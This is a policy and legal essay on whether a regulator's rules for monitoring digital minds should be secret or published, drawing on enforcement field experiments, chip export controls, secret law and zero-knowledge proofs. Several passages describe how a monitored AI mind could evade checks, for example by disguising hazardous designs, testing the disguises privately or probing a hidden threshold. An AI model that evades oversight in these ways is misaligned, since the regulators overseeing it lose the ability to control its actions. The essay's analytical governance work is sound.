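Field experiments on secrecy in enforcement have mostly kept the rule public and varied how easily people could predict the inspections. Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) provides the theory, using police patrols on a road to analyze whether schools should announce what will be on a test.

Suppose ten patrols each watch one kilometre of a 100-kilometre road, and speeding along one kilometre is worth 5 to a driver. If the fine is 40 and nobody knows where the patrols are, the expected fine per kilometre is 4, so drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce the locations, drivers slow down on those ten kilometres. With a fine of 60, the expected fine is 6, so hidden patrols deter speeding on all 100 kilometres, while announced patrols still deter it on only ten. Hiding the patrols is therefore better only if the expected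 penalty is large enough to deter people who don't know where the patrols are.

Lazear applies the same reasoning to students. Those who find learning difficult need concentrated incentives, so the school should tell them exactly what the test requires.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of drink-driving checkpoints with the police of Rajasthan, India, in 2010 and 2011. According to a summary in CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, part of a catalogue of policing research, 147 police stations ran checkpoints and 76 served as controls. Each police chief named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations always used the best one, on the same day or days of the week as far as possible. Others rotated among all three on random nights. The checks ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week.

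Drivers knew that drunk driving was illegal but had almost no experience of enforcement. Surveyors who spent 925 nights at control stations saw a checkpoint on only seven nights.

Across all treated stations, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% during the crackdown and the three months after it. (The paper's abstract attributes these figures to the rotating checkpoints, but the body gives them for stations with fixed and rotating checkpoints together.) In stations with rotating checkpoints, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, though the evidence on deaths is weaker. Stations with fixed checkpoints showed much smaller changes, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

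The arrest figures suggest that drivers learned where the fixed checkpoints were. At fixed locations, but not at rotating ones, police who checked more often caught fewer drunk drivers per night. After the crackdown, police held one last check at the second-best location in each area. Compared with control areas, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers where checkpoints had rotated and 32% fewer where police had only ever checked the best location. Some drivers who had met a checkpoint on one road apparently avoided the next road as well, although this effect wore off in about 39 days in the areas with fixed checkpoints.

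Banerjee and colleagues then fitted a model of driver learning to these data and used it to look for the best police strategy. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best campaign would last about 100 days, to convince them that every road is risky. If drivers had correctly understood how intense the checks would be and how long they would last, the best campaign would take 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road. The advantage of surprise therefore depends on what people expect, and it may be smaller for subjects who know the regulator well.

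Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a 2015 trial with the national fisheries service. The trial covered 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between street markets. Inspectors visited 83 of them, 39 on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To measure sales, researchers sent shoppers who posed as customers and asked for hake.

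Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19.2 percentage points compared with circuits that received neither inspections nor a publicity campaign. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6.0 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The difference between the two schedules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036).

Vendors knew about the ban before the trial, but they learned from the inspections how inspectors applied it. Some vendors moved their hake to a cooler at the back of the stall. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. The written rule forbade the sale of frozen hake too, but inspectors rarely fined anyone for it, and vendors worked this out. After the fourth visit, almost every vendor who still sold hake either hid it or claimed it was frozen.

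More frequent inspections may even have helped the vendors. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16.2 points and twice-weekly visits by only 7.0, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that frequent visits let vendors find the system's weaknesses sooner. The vendors the ban was meant to stop discovered a hidden gap between the published ban and what inspectors punished, much as a mind can learn a hidden rule from its verdicts.

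The trial also tested a publicity campaign that told shoppers about the ban. The campaign alone reduced sales by about 13 points, the same as inspections alone, and none of the vendors exposed only to the campaign hid or froze their fish. Customers can help enforce a rule only if it is public.

**Announced monitoring days in the United States.** *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) examines what happens when the monitoring dates are public as well. Under the Clean Air Act, counties must keep particle pollution below a national limit. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure the air only once every six days, and it posts the coming year's calendar on its website.

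Zou used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution on days between scheduled readings. Particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap rose to more than 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, and it almost vanished after a period of clean air. Sites that measured every day showed no gap, and the gap disappeared when a monitor was retired. Local governments may have helped coordinate the response, since cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day.

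Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that local authorities shut down strategically. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

Zou's study has no group with a secret calendar, so it can't show how much secrecy would have helped. It does show that daily monitoring removes the gap without secrecy, though this costs more. The agency estimated in 1993 that a site cost $41,000 a year with daily monitoring and $21,000 with monitoring every sixth day. The mind's compliance check already covers every day's trace, so the registered machine has no unmonitored days.

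| Study | Was the rule public? | What could people know about inspections? |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Yes | Drivers could learn the fixed locations but had to guess the rotating ones |
| Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak | Yes | Vendors could learn the regular schedule but had to guess the random one |
| Zou | Yes | Everyone could read the calendar |

The two experiments are good evidence for hiding the time and place of inspections but not for hiding the rule, although defenders of secret rules could easily cite them as if they were.

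Speed cameras in a suburb of Prague are a closer comparison. The city fined only drivers who exceeded the limit by at least 14 km/h, and it never announced this tolerance. Drivers didn't cluster just below the hidden threshold, so they evidently hadn't found it. This suggests that a threshold can stay secret among people who rarely get a verdict and aren't looking for it. But those drivers also had the posted speed limit to guide them, while a mind under a secret rule would have no published limit at all.

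### Chips designed to fit a published threshold

US export controls on AI chips are probably the best support for the argument that publishing a rule helps people avoid it. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, published a rule requiring a licence to sell certain chips to China. The rule covered chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.

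Nvidia's A100 chip met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but a transfer rate of 400. It later did the same with its faster H100 to make the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips.

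Nvidia obeyed the rule as written. But the government used the two numbers as a proxy for China's ability to train advanced models, and a slower connection between chips reduced that ability much less than the government had hoped. Nvidia read the rule, adjusted cheaply and sold chips that were nearly as useful, so the first three premises hold up well.

In October 2023 the Bureau removed the condition on transfer rates. The new rule covered any chip that scored 4,800 or more, and some chips with lower scores depending on their performance per square millimetre. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its score was about 2,370, just below another cut-off at 2,400, but it had more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it was well suited to running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, but relented that summer. In January 2026 the Bureau began to consider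 licences for China case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule now counts memory bandwidth, whose omission Nvidia had exploited with the H20, but it is also much more permissive.

It is less clear that a secret threshold would have worked better. An exporter has to know whether a shipment needs a licence. If the thresholds had been secret, Nvidia would have had to ask about each chip, and a few answers about versions with different transfer rates would have revealed the same loophole. Secrecy might still have delayed this, since testing a threshold with a new chip costs far more than testing one with a proposed payment. But every other chipmaker would have faced the same uncertainty, including those that did not want to get around the rule. The notice about the H20 was a compromise between a secret rule and a public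 one, because the government addressed it to one company, which then made it public.

The 2023 revision addressed a flaw in the rule itself, which was that a chip could escape the rule by failing one condition and still be almost as useful for training. Because the rule was public, outsiders could see this loophole and press the government to close it.

### A published test that models had already seen

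SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. Developers used it to compare how well AI models fix faulty code. Because the problems and their solutions were on the internet, they could end up in the models' training data.

In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of a coding benchmark and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model can then score well by remembering solutions, even if nobody intended this. A digital mind trained on public text might likewise absorb a published list of hazards, and ways to disguise them, before it had any goal of evading the list.

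However, the audit also found a fault that publication helps to expose. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. If the tests had been secret, a developer whose model failed one of them would have had great difficulty proving that the test was wrong. A mind refused under a buggy secret predicate would have the same difficulty.

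Benchmark makers can avoid this dilemma. They can disclose the skill they are testing and some sample problems, keep the real problems secret, and write new ones when the old ones leak. A regulator can't do this with a list of hazards. The secret problems are a sample from a publicly known subject, much as Lazear's hidden patrols enforce a known speed limit.

### When disclosure really enables gaming

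Legal scholars have made similar distinctions about the algorithms that governments and companies use to judge people. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that people can game such an algorithm only in a fairly narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about it. This depends on how closely the algorithm's measurements track what the decision should be based on, how easily people can alter those measurements, and whether the alterations lead to wrong decisions. Because these factors vary between algorithms, Cofone and Strandburg reject blanket claims that algorithms must stay secret to prevent gaming, and they think regulators can often disclose a good deal without harm.

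By these criteria, the case for keeping the threshold T secret is weak. The number of training operations is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and a mind can reduce that number with a more efficient training method without making the model less capable. That is a serious problem with the rule, but hiding T does little to fix it. More efficient methods save money with or without a threshold, so the mind would look for them anyway, and knowing T would only let it work out how much efficiency it needs.

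The case for secrecy is much stronger for the list rule. Each entry identifies a real hazard, so an honest match is rarely a mistake. But a mind that can read the entries knows which designs to disguise and can test its disguises in private until one fails to match. It may also learn of hazards it had never considered, which makes publication more dangerous even if no one tries to evade the rule.

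Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, treat gaming as a series of moves. An algorithm estimates a quality that is hard to measure, people change their behaviour to get a better result, and whoever runs the algorithm responds with a countermove. Their examples include credit scores, hiring and criminal investigations. They argue that the law already encourages some of these moves and discourages others, often without a clear policy, and that the results for accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy are mixed.

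On this view, secrecy is one of several ways to counter evasion. A regulator can also measure something closer to the harm, as the Bureau tried to do in 2023, or punish the disguise itself, as Chile's inspectors could have done by fining vendors who falsely claimed their hake was frozen. Unlike secrecy, these two methods still work after violators learn about them.

Secrecy also affects violators unequally. A company that hires former officials, or a mind with many copies, can find a secret threshold and go right up to it. A single cautious mind stays far below the threshold, even though it is less likely to do serious harm.

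## Due process and the case against secret law

Even if a secret rule deterred violations better than a published one, it could still be wrong to punish people under a rule they could not read. Governments do make such rules. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, calls secret law an entrenched part of US national security, where secret rules, directives and legal interpretations have governed electronic surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings.

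### Four demands that publication meets

Suppose the regulator enforces a secret list rule. On day 40 it announces that the mind's trace matched an entry, and the data centre suspends the lease. The mind could make four separate complaints:

- It had no *notice*. It couldn't have known before it acted that the design was forbidden.
- It can't *contest* the verdict, because it doesn't know what the verdict was based on.
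- There is no *public control*. Voters and legislators can't judge the list, so they can't hold the people who wrote it to account.
- It can't tell whether it got *equal application*. The regulator may have used a shorter list for a company it favours.

Publishing the list would largely meet all four demands, whereas a zero-knowledge proof about a secret list meets some of them much better than others.

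Proofs work best for showing equal application, because a scheme like that of Kroll and colleagues lets people check that everyone faced the same list. But Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently applied rule can still be unfair. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) discusses the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, which used keywords such as "tea party" to choose which applications for tax-exempt status to examine closely. According to figures the paper cites from the agency's inspector general, employees flagged every conservative applicant from mid-2010 to mid-2012 but fewer than a third of progressive ones. The agency could still have committed to its keywords and proved that it checked every name against them in the same way.

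Bamberger and colleagues suggest adding a review board with a public certification procedure. The board might run the secret algorithm on a benchmark sample of cases to look for bias. Each later audit would come with a proof that a certified algorithm chose the taxpayer, while the algorithm and the taxpayer's data stayed secret.

The board should choose its sample after the agency has committed to the algorithm, or the agency could write one that behaves well only on those cases. Suppose the board draws 500 cases at random and can recognise unfair treatment. If the hidden rule mistreats 1% of applicants, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But if the rule targets a single applicant out of a million, the sample has only a 0.05% chance of including that person. Sampling can therefore reveal bias against a group, but to prevent the targeting of individuals,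 the board would have to restrict what the rule can refer to, for example by banning names, and require a proof that the committed rule respects the restriction.

**Notice.** A proof about a secret rule doesn't tell anyone what the rule forbids. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests every year whether banks could survive a financial crisis, and it can halt a bank's dividends or block its acquisitions. In 2015 it defended keeping the test details secret, arguing that banks that knew them could more easily circumvent the tests. Bamberger and colleagues report that differences between the banks' own figures and the Federal Reserve's caused controversy every year, and that the Government Accountability Office warned in 2016 that the lack of transparency could inhibit compliance. They propose that the Federal Reserve give each bank a zero-knowledge proof that its test had passed a public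 certification process. The bank would then know that the test was properly approved, but not how much capital it needed to pass.

The regulator can give some notice by disclosing information alongside the proof. If it publishes a range for the secret threshold T, for example, the mind can tell which runs are certainly safe and which are certainly forbidden, but it has no notice about runs inside the range.

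The regulator could also give advance rulings on plans, although these would soon reveal a secret threshold. If the regulator publishes a list rule as hashes, the mind can check a design itself without asking for a ruling. But it can only hash a finished design, so it can't tell at the start of a year-long project whether the result will be lawful.

The mind could contest a verdict by arguing that the record is wrong, that the regulator misapplied the rule, or that the rule shouldn't cover this case. A proof that the verdict follows from the committed rule and the committed trace rebuts the claim of misapplication. It also helps resolve a dispute about the record, to the extent that the commitment fixes what the record contained.

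A proof doesn't help the mind argue that the rule shouldn't cover its case. Suppose the mind was designing an antidote, and its design matched the entry for the poison because the two molecules are similar. To explain this, the mind has to know which entry it matched. Telling it after the verdict would usually reveal little more, since the mind already has the matching design and has just learned that it is forbidden. With a threshold rule, the same disclosure would reveal the whole secret.

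The regulator can prove to outsiders that a hidden rule has certain properties, but somebody has to choose which properties to prove. Bamberger and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a proof requires an exact statement. An agency that wants to prove its algorithm unbiased has to define bias, and the public can then debate that definition. But they also warn that limited disclosure makes mistakes harder to find and prevents the unexpected discoveries that come from reading more widely. For example, probably nobody would have thought to demand a proof that the first US chip rule lacked the loophole that Nvidia used.

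Commitments also make mistakes harder to correct. An agency that finds an error in its committed rule can't fix it without breaking the link between its past and future proofs. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that the people who run such a system may need a procedure for reopening commitments when something unforeseen happens.

### Whether secret law is wrong even when it does no harm

These demands matter for practical reasons, since people who lack notice break rules by accident and people who can't contest a verdict suffer from its errors. Some philosophers and legal scholars also object to secret law on more general grounds.

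One objection to secret law rests on the definition of law. Dakota Rudesill, a legal scholar, writes in *Coming to Terms With Secret Law* (2015) that several otherwise different theories describe law as rules that people have to follow. Thomas Aquinas called law a rule and measure that can create obligations, and H. L. A. Hart also wrote of rules of obligation. Lon Fuller held that a legal system fails if it has no rules and decides each case ad hoc. Jeremy Waldron says that law mainly demands compliance from its subjects. Rudesill concludes that, under all these views, law must be published to some extent, both to the officials who administer it and to the people subject to it.

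People can comply with a rule they don't know, as a defender of secret predicates might point out. A mind that never thinks about hazardous designs will get "permitted" every day under a secret list, but the rule plays no part in its decisions. The daily check can't distinguish this mind from one that read the rule and chose to obey it. That may not matter to a regulator that cares only about outcomes. But if law is supposed to give people reasons they can use when deciding how to act, a secret rule fails even when nobody breaks it.

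Gowder's *The Rule of Law and Equality* bases the requirement on equality instead. His principles apply directly to officials who use force against people, and only indirectly to legislators. They imply that officials may act under a law only if it has certain features, such as being general and available to citizens. In the example, the wrong would therefore occur when the data centre suspends the lease on the regulator's orders. A secret list that nobody enforced would be much less objectionable on this view.

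Neither argument has to be absolute. Celano says in *Publicity and the Rule of Law* that his arguments give only *pro tanto* reasons for publicity, which other considerations can outweigh. A list of ways to build weapons is an obvious candidate for an exception.

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for whether a policy that affects other people's rights is just. Roughly, the policy is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hypothetical publicity, since the test doesn't require anyone to actually announce the policy. The encyclopedia contrasts it with actual publicity, which concerns questions such as whether voters should vote in secret.

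Whether a secret rule passes the test depends on how one describes the policy. A secret list seems to fail if the policy means the entries themselves, because publishing them would help violators. But the regulator could openly say, "We check designs against a list of hazards, and we keep the entries secret so that nobody can use them." This policy still works after the regulator announces it, and SecureDNA in effect makes this announcement.

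Kant's test still excludes some rules under either description. The rule described earlier, which extracts the mind's secret key one bit at a time, works only if the mind doesn't know about it. If the regulator announced, "Our hidden rules may be designed to extract your keys", the mind would change its keys or refuse to take part. Announcing that a hidden rule belongs to an approved class doesn't cause this problem, so the class proofs meet part of what the test requires.

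According to Hooker's *Publicity in morality*, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that the principles that determine right and wrong should perhaps stay secret, because publicising them would not maximise utility. Hooker disagrees. His theory judges acts by rules that must be suitable for public acceptance, an idea that John Rawls traced to Kant. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have attacked Hooker's theory on this point.

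Sidgwick's argument applies well to the list of hazards, because a utilitarian has good reason to hide the list if publishing it would teach people how to cause a disaster. But the regulator, unlike a moral philosopher who keeps a principle private, suspends people's leases for violating its secret rules. Its utility calculation therefore has to include the harm that secrecy does to people who want to obey, such as the loss of lawful activity they give up to be safe. The regulator also makes this calculation about its own secrets, and the people who would be harmed can't check it.

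**Harmless secrecy.** Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, regards secret law as objectionable even when it does no harm. To test this view, suppose the secret list contains a single design, too difficult for any mind ever to produce. No verdict will ever be "forbidden", nobody is deterred from anything lawful, and nobody has to defend themselves. The only difference from a public rule is that the people in whose name the state acts don't know what it has forbidden. If that is a loss, it is a loss of public control, and a proof that the state applies the rule consistently doesn't make up for it.

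Secret law differs from obscure law. Few people have read their country's whole tax code, but anyone with a question can look up the answer or pay somebody who knows. Obscurity isn't automatically a problem, but it becomes as bad as secrecy when it prevents people from getting information they need as citizens. For example, if a regulator published its predicate as ten million lines of unexplained code, the predicate would be public in name only.

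### A public duty with secret enforcement

The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen distinguishes *conduct rules*, which tell the public what to do, from *decision rules*, which tell officials how to respond. If the two can be separated, a state might publish all duties and still hide how it enforces them.

In the earlier example of the Prague suburb, the speed limit was a conduct rule and the unannounced tolerance was a decision rule. The police in Rajasthan likewise kept secret only where they would check. In both cases, a driver who obeyed the published law had nothing to fear from the secret part.

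This suggests that hidden enforcement must never punish anything the published rule allows. In the earlier notation, let P_pub be the published predicate and P_sec the secret one that triggers a penalty. Then for every trace τ, if P_sec(τ) = forbidden, P_pub(τ) must also be forbidden.

This condition is easy to prove for thresholds. Suppose the regulator publishes a limit of 10^26 operations but imposes penalties only above a secret, higher number. The regulator commits to the secret number and proves that it is at least 10^26. A mind that stays under the published limit will not be penalized, whatever the secret number is. It has full notice of its duty and doesn't know only how far it could exceed the limit without penalty.

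For more complicated rules, the regulator can avoid proving this for every possible trace. Each time it imposes a penalty, it can instead show that the penalized trace broke the published rule. The mind can then contest the penalty under a rule it can read.

However, a decision rule can meet this condition and still be unjust. "Penalize only minds that have criticised the regulator" never punishes a mind that obeyed the published limit, but it is discriminatory. Hidden enforcement therefore also needs some proof that rules are applied equally. Inspections can also be a burden even if they find nothing. The tax agency used its keywords only to choose which applications to examine more closely, but this still caused a scandal.

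Suppose a regulator publishes a vague duty, such as "produce no hazardous designs", and uses a secret list to determine which designs count as hazardous. The regulator could call the list a decision rule, but that label is misleading if nobody can tell from the published words what the list contains.

To test whether a secret list creates new duties, a panel of experts could apply the published duty to a mixture of listed and unlisted designs without seeing the list. If they pick out 98 of 100 listed designs as hazardous, the list mostly records what a careful person would already know. If they pick out 40, the other 60 entries create duties that even experts could not have discovered. SecureDNA's emerging threats would probably be among the entries the experts miss.

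The regulator could still use such entries to block a design, as long as it didn't punish the mind for producing it. SecureDNA works roughly like this, since a customer whose order matches the list doesn't get the DNA. The lack of notice matters much less when there is no penalty, but a refusal can still harm somebody doing honest research, so the customer needs a way to contest it.

In some publicly accessible places in Britain, the conduct rules themselves are hidden. Private owners control many squares and walkways that look like ordinary public land. They can forbid things that are lawful on public land, such as protest and photography. Guards can enforce these bans without visitors being told beforehand, so visitors learn of a ban when they are stopped. When the *Guardian* asked about these places in 2017, most councils refused to say where they were or what restrictions applied. London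 has since adopted a charter for public spaces, which its planning authorities have had to apply since 2021.

### Rules for governing secret law

In the United States, secret law comes from all three branches of government. Since the 1970s, Congress's annual defence and intelligence acts have usually included classified addenda. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issues classified opinions that have the same legal force as the statutes they interpret, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. In the judicial branch, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also issues classified opinions.

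Rudesill argues that the country should decide openly whether to tolerate secret law, and he proposes principles for governing it if the country allows it. One of them, the "Anti-Kafka" principle, would ban secret criminal law, or even all secret law. Its name refers to Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero is prosecuted under law he can't find out. The table applies Rudesill's principles to a secret predicate.

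| Rudesill's principle | Equivalent for a secret predicate | What cryptography can add |
|---|---|---|
| Public law overrides secret law | The predicate never forbids what a published law permits | A proof of this, for rules of a simple form |
| The public learns that a secret law exists | The regulator announces each new predicate | A dated commitment that fixes the text |
| By default, secret law expires and the state announces it on set dates | The predicate lapses and the regulator opens the commitment | A check that the opened text is the one it used |
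| Congress can see all records of secret law | Legislators receive every predicate | A check that they received the real ones |
| No secret criminal law | No punishment under a secret predicate | Nothing |

An ordinary commitment can't force the regulator to open it on the due date. Everyone can see if the regulator refuses, but only a court or a legislature can do anything about it. The ban on secret criminal law also has no technical substitute, because it limits what the state may do with any verdict, however reliable.

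The legal scholar Orin Kerr proposes a "rule of lenity" for surveillance, under which judges would interpret a statute narrowly and in favour of the individual when it is unclear how much power it gives the government. Judges could then no longer use an ambiguity to expand the government's powers in a secret ruling. A predicate would follow the same rule if it returned "permitted" whenever the published law is unclear.

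The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears government surveillance requests in secret, and its interpretations of the law serve as precedents. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics say these rulings form a body of secret law that discards privacy protections enacted by Congress. The executive branch replies that national security requires complete secrecy about surveillance practices and proceedings.

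The USA Freedom Act of 2015 requires the release of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's novel interpretations of law, but it doesn't clearly cover older ones. In October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union asked the court to release those as well, arguing that people can't have a meaningful democratic debate about surveillance without seeing the rulings that set the precedents.

These opinions raise a different problem from the mind's secret list because they mainly tell officials what they may do to citizens, and a citizen can't break a rule addressed to officials. Lack of notice is therefore a smaller issue than lack of public control, since voters can't object to a power they don't know the government claims. The proofs in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* could show that an agency stayed within a secret ruling, but not that the ruling was a fair reading of the statute.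 The executive branch's argument is also weaker for legal interpretations than for operations, because the government can publish its view that a statute allows it to collect certain kinds of records without saying whose records it collects.

Rudesill argues that if the executive branch, or a court sitting in secret, concludes that the government need not follow a law, the rule of law and the separation of powers require it at least to say so publicly.

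### When secret software supplies the evidence

Criminal courts have had to decide how much a defendant may learn about secret software used to link them to a crime. In these cases the procedure is secret, but the defendant is accused of breaking a public law, such as the prohibition on murder.

**TrueAllele**, a program made by Cybergenetics, analyses DNA evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes more than fifteen years of attempts by defendants to see its source code. They wanted to challenge the admissibility of the evidence, and they relied on the constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them.

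The company withheld the code on the grounds that it was a trade secret. The company and prosecutors argued that the defence didn't need it, because courts could judge the program's reliability from published articles, operating manuals, more than thirty validation studies and rulings in eighteen other jurisdictions that had admitted its results. In *Chubbs*, a trial court ordered disclosure, but the California Court of Appeal vacated the order because the defence hadn't shown a sufficiently specific need for the code.

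To meet this requirement, the defence has to show a specific need by pointing to a likely fault in the program, and the best way to find one is to read the code. The earlier rulings may also be weaker evidence than their number suggests, because courts that admitted the results without access to the code could not have known about errors that only the code would reveal.

The right to confront witnesses is also hard to apply. A defence lawyer can cross-examine Mark Perlin, the company's founder, about the program's design, but Perlin can't account for each step it took in a particular case. He had testified that "TrueAllele does the work, we don't." One view in these cases was still that his testimony satisfied the right, even if the defence had no access to the code. In another case, *Pickett*, the company offered to let the defence inspect the code only at the prosecutor's office and under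 a non-disclosure agreement.

This secrecy doesn't prevent evasion, because reading the code wouldn't help a suspect leave less DNA behind. The trade secret protects the company against competitors, and defendants aren't competitors. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) argues that trade secret law offers no good reason to withhold this information from the defence. It also describes other obstacles. Some vendors' contracts prevent independent audits, and defendants often lack expert witnesses. Defence lawyers also often can't look for evidence of innocence in the national DNA databases that police search for evidence of guilt.

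**Stingrays.** The police had a better argument for hiding the Stingray, a device that tricks nearby phones into revealing information. If people know how the police track phones, some of them may be able to avoid it. *Law Enforcement Privilege* (Wexler 2025) describes how police across the United States kept the device secret for more than a decade while using evidence from it in court. They routinely used it without a warrant, misleadingly left it out of applications to judges, and sometimes lied about it in hearings. The sales contracts required police to withhold information about the device even if a court ordered them to disclose it. When courts rejected the secrecy claims, prosecutors sometimes dropped the charges rather than explain the technology. The secret came out because a defendant who represented himself spent years in prison researching it.

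The law enforcement privilege made this secrecy possible. It lets prosecutors use the results of an investigative method while hiding how the method works. Courts first decide whether the privilege applies, then weigh the interest in secrecy against the interest in disclosure. Federal opinions have cited the privilege more than 1,100 times in forty years.

Wexler accepts that the privilege has a serious purpose, but she thinks courts apply the wrong test. They ask whether the method would become less effective if people knew about it. That risk is the reason for having the privilege, and it applies to many investigative methods, so the test excludes very little. She proposes that judges instead ask what conditions the police had placed on access to the information before the dispute arose. Police can answer this in open court without revealing the secret. If a court order can protect the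 information at least as well as the police did, the judge should normally order disclosure to the defence.

Wexler's test would work well for secret predicates. If the regulator had given its list to three contractors under a confidentiality agreement, it would struggle to explain why the mind's expert couldn't see the list on the same terms. The claim of secrecy is much more credible if nobody holds the list in readable form, as with SecureDNA.

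Wexler also explains what the public loses when defendants can't challenge hidden methods. Without a warrant, the police tapped a phone booth in *Katz* and collected 12,898 location points from one person's phone in *Carpenter*. The Supreme Court ruled against the police both times, which was possible only because the defendants knew what the police had done. A right to contest a verdict therefore also gives the public some control over the rules.

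Many defendants never ask for the code. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study based on interviews with public defenders, finds that they may never learn that software was used. Sometimes the government chooses not to tell them, and sometimes a report mentions the software only in technical terms that a lawyer wouldn't recognise. If the defence raises doubts, the prosecution can withdraw the evidence or offer a plea deal, and then no court rules on the software.

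### Proofs for the defence

Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, propose building zero-knowledge proofs into investigative software. They start from real cases in which police collected evidence with a modified peer-to-peer program, which exchanges files directly between computers. With their mechanism, the police could later answer a defence expert's challenges in full, and the expert could verify the answers without seeing the software. They built a proof of concept to show that this is technically feasible.

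Bamberger and colleagues set out a related procedure for forensic software that a regulator has to approve.

1. The regulator writes a document that specifies the approved program, adds a statement that the program passed its tests, and digitally signs both.
2. The prosecution runs the program on the evidence D and gets the result T.
3. The prosecution proves that it has a document with the regulator's valid signature, and that the program specified in this document returns T when given D.
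4. The court and the defence check the proof with standard software.

This would prevent the prosecution from quietly using a version other than the one the regulator approved. Bamberger and colleagues describe that problem with the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program used by New York City's medical examiner. The regulator approved it without specifying which later changes would require a new approval, so unidentified employees in the medical examiner's office apparently decided this themselves.

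When the regulator signs a specification, it must decide whether to sign a program written in a high-level language or one exact executable file. The prosecution can run the first on any suitable computer, but it may need a new approval for every new machine to run the second. Bamberger and colleagues add that the procedure is meant for programs with a legitimate reason for secrecy, a reason they don't think the New York tool had.

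The proof doesn't show that the approved program is accurate. If the program wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand, each of those people will get a valid proof that the approved program produced the match. The defence can challenge the error rate with validation studies, but it can't look for the cause.

Bitan and colleagues' design gives the defence more, because the defence's expert can ask questions. Suppose the defendant says the police program searched private folders on his computer as well as the files he was sharing. The police could prove that the program they committed to never opens a folder outside the shared one, provided both sides agree on an exact definition of "shared". But the expert has to think of the questions without seeing the code, and might not ask about a fault that someone reading the code could have noticed.

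The number of questions is also a problem, because Bamberger and colleagues warn that answers can leak information together even if each one reveals very little. An expert who could ask unlimited questions about a secret threshold would find it the same way the mind did. A court would therefore have to limit the questions to protect the secret, and each limit would restrict how far the defendant could contest the evidence.

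The police also need to have the proof system in place before they collect the evidence. It doesn't help if the defendant and their public defender don't know that the police used the software, or if no one pays for an expert to interpret the answers.

Proofs that are easy to produce might even increase secrecy. Bamberger and colleagues observe that redacting documents by hand is expensive, which can encourage people to disclose more than they have to. An agency that can generate a proof automatically may stop disclosing material that it could safely have released. Judges might also accept weak claims of secrecy more readily if the defence gets a proof in return.

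But Bitan and colleagues consider how the technology could also count against police who did not use it. At present, police can argue that a court has to choose between keeping their software secret and letting the defence examine it. That argument becomes less convincing if the police could have built in a way to answer the defence's questions and chose not to.

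## Secret rules about what a mind may think

In those criminal cases, the defendants were charged with things they had allegedly done. A predicate applied to a mind's whole trace can also forbid thoughts, and many people would reject any such rule. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought includes not having to reveal one's thoughts, not being punished for them and not having them improperly altered. A zero-knowledge check doesn't reveal the thoughts, but penalizing a mind for a forbidden thought would still violate the second of these freedoms.

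Suppose, though, that some rule of this kind is justified. A very capable mind might imagine a person in such detail that the imagined person really suffers, which philosophers call mind crime. Or it might work out how to build a weapon that could kill millions. What further harm does the regulator do by keeping the rule secret?

### Thoughts a mind can't see coming

With most rules about conduct, a mind can consider a plan, see that it may be unlawful, and drop it. If the rule covers thought, considering the plan may already break the rule.

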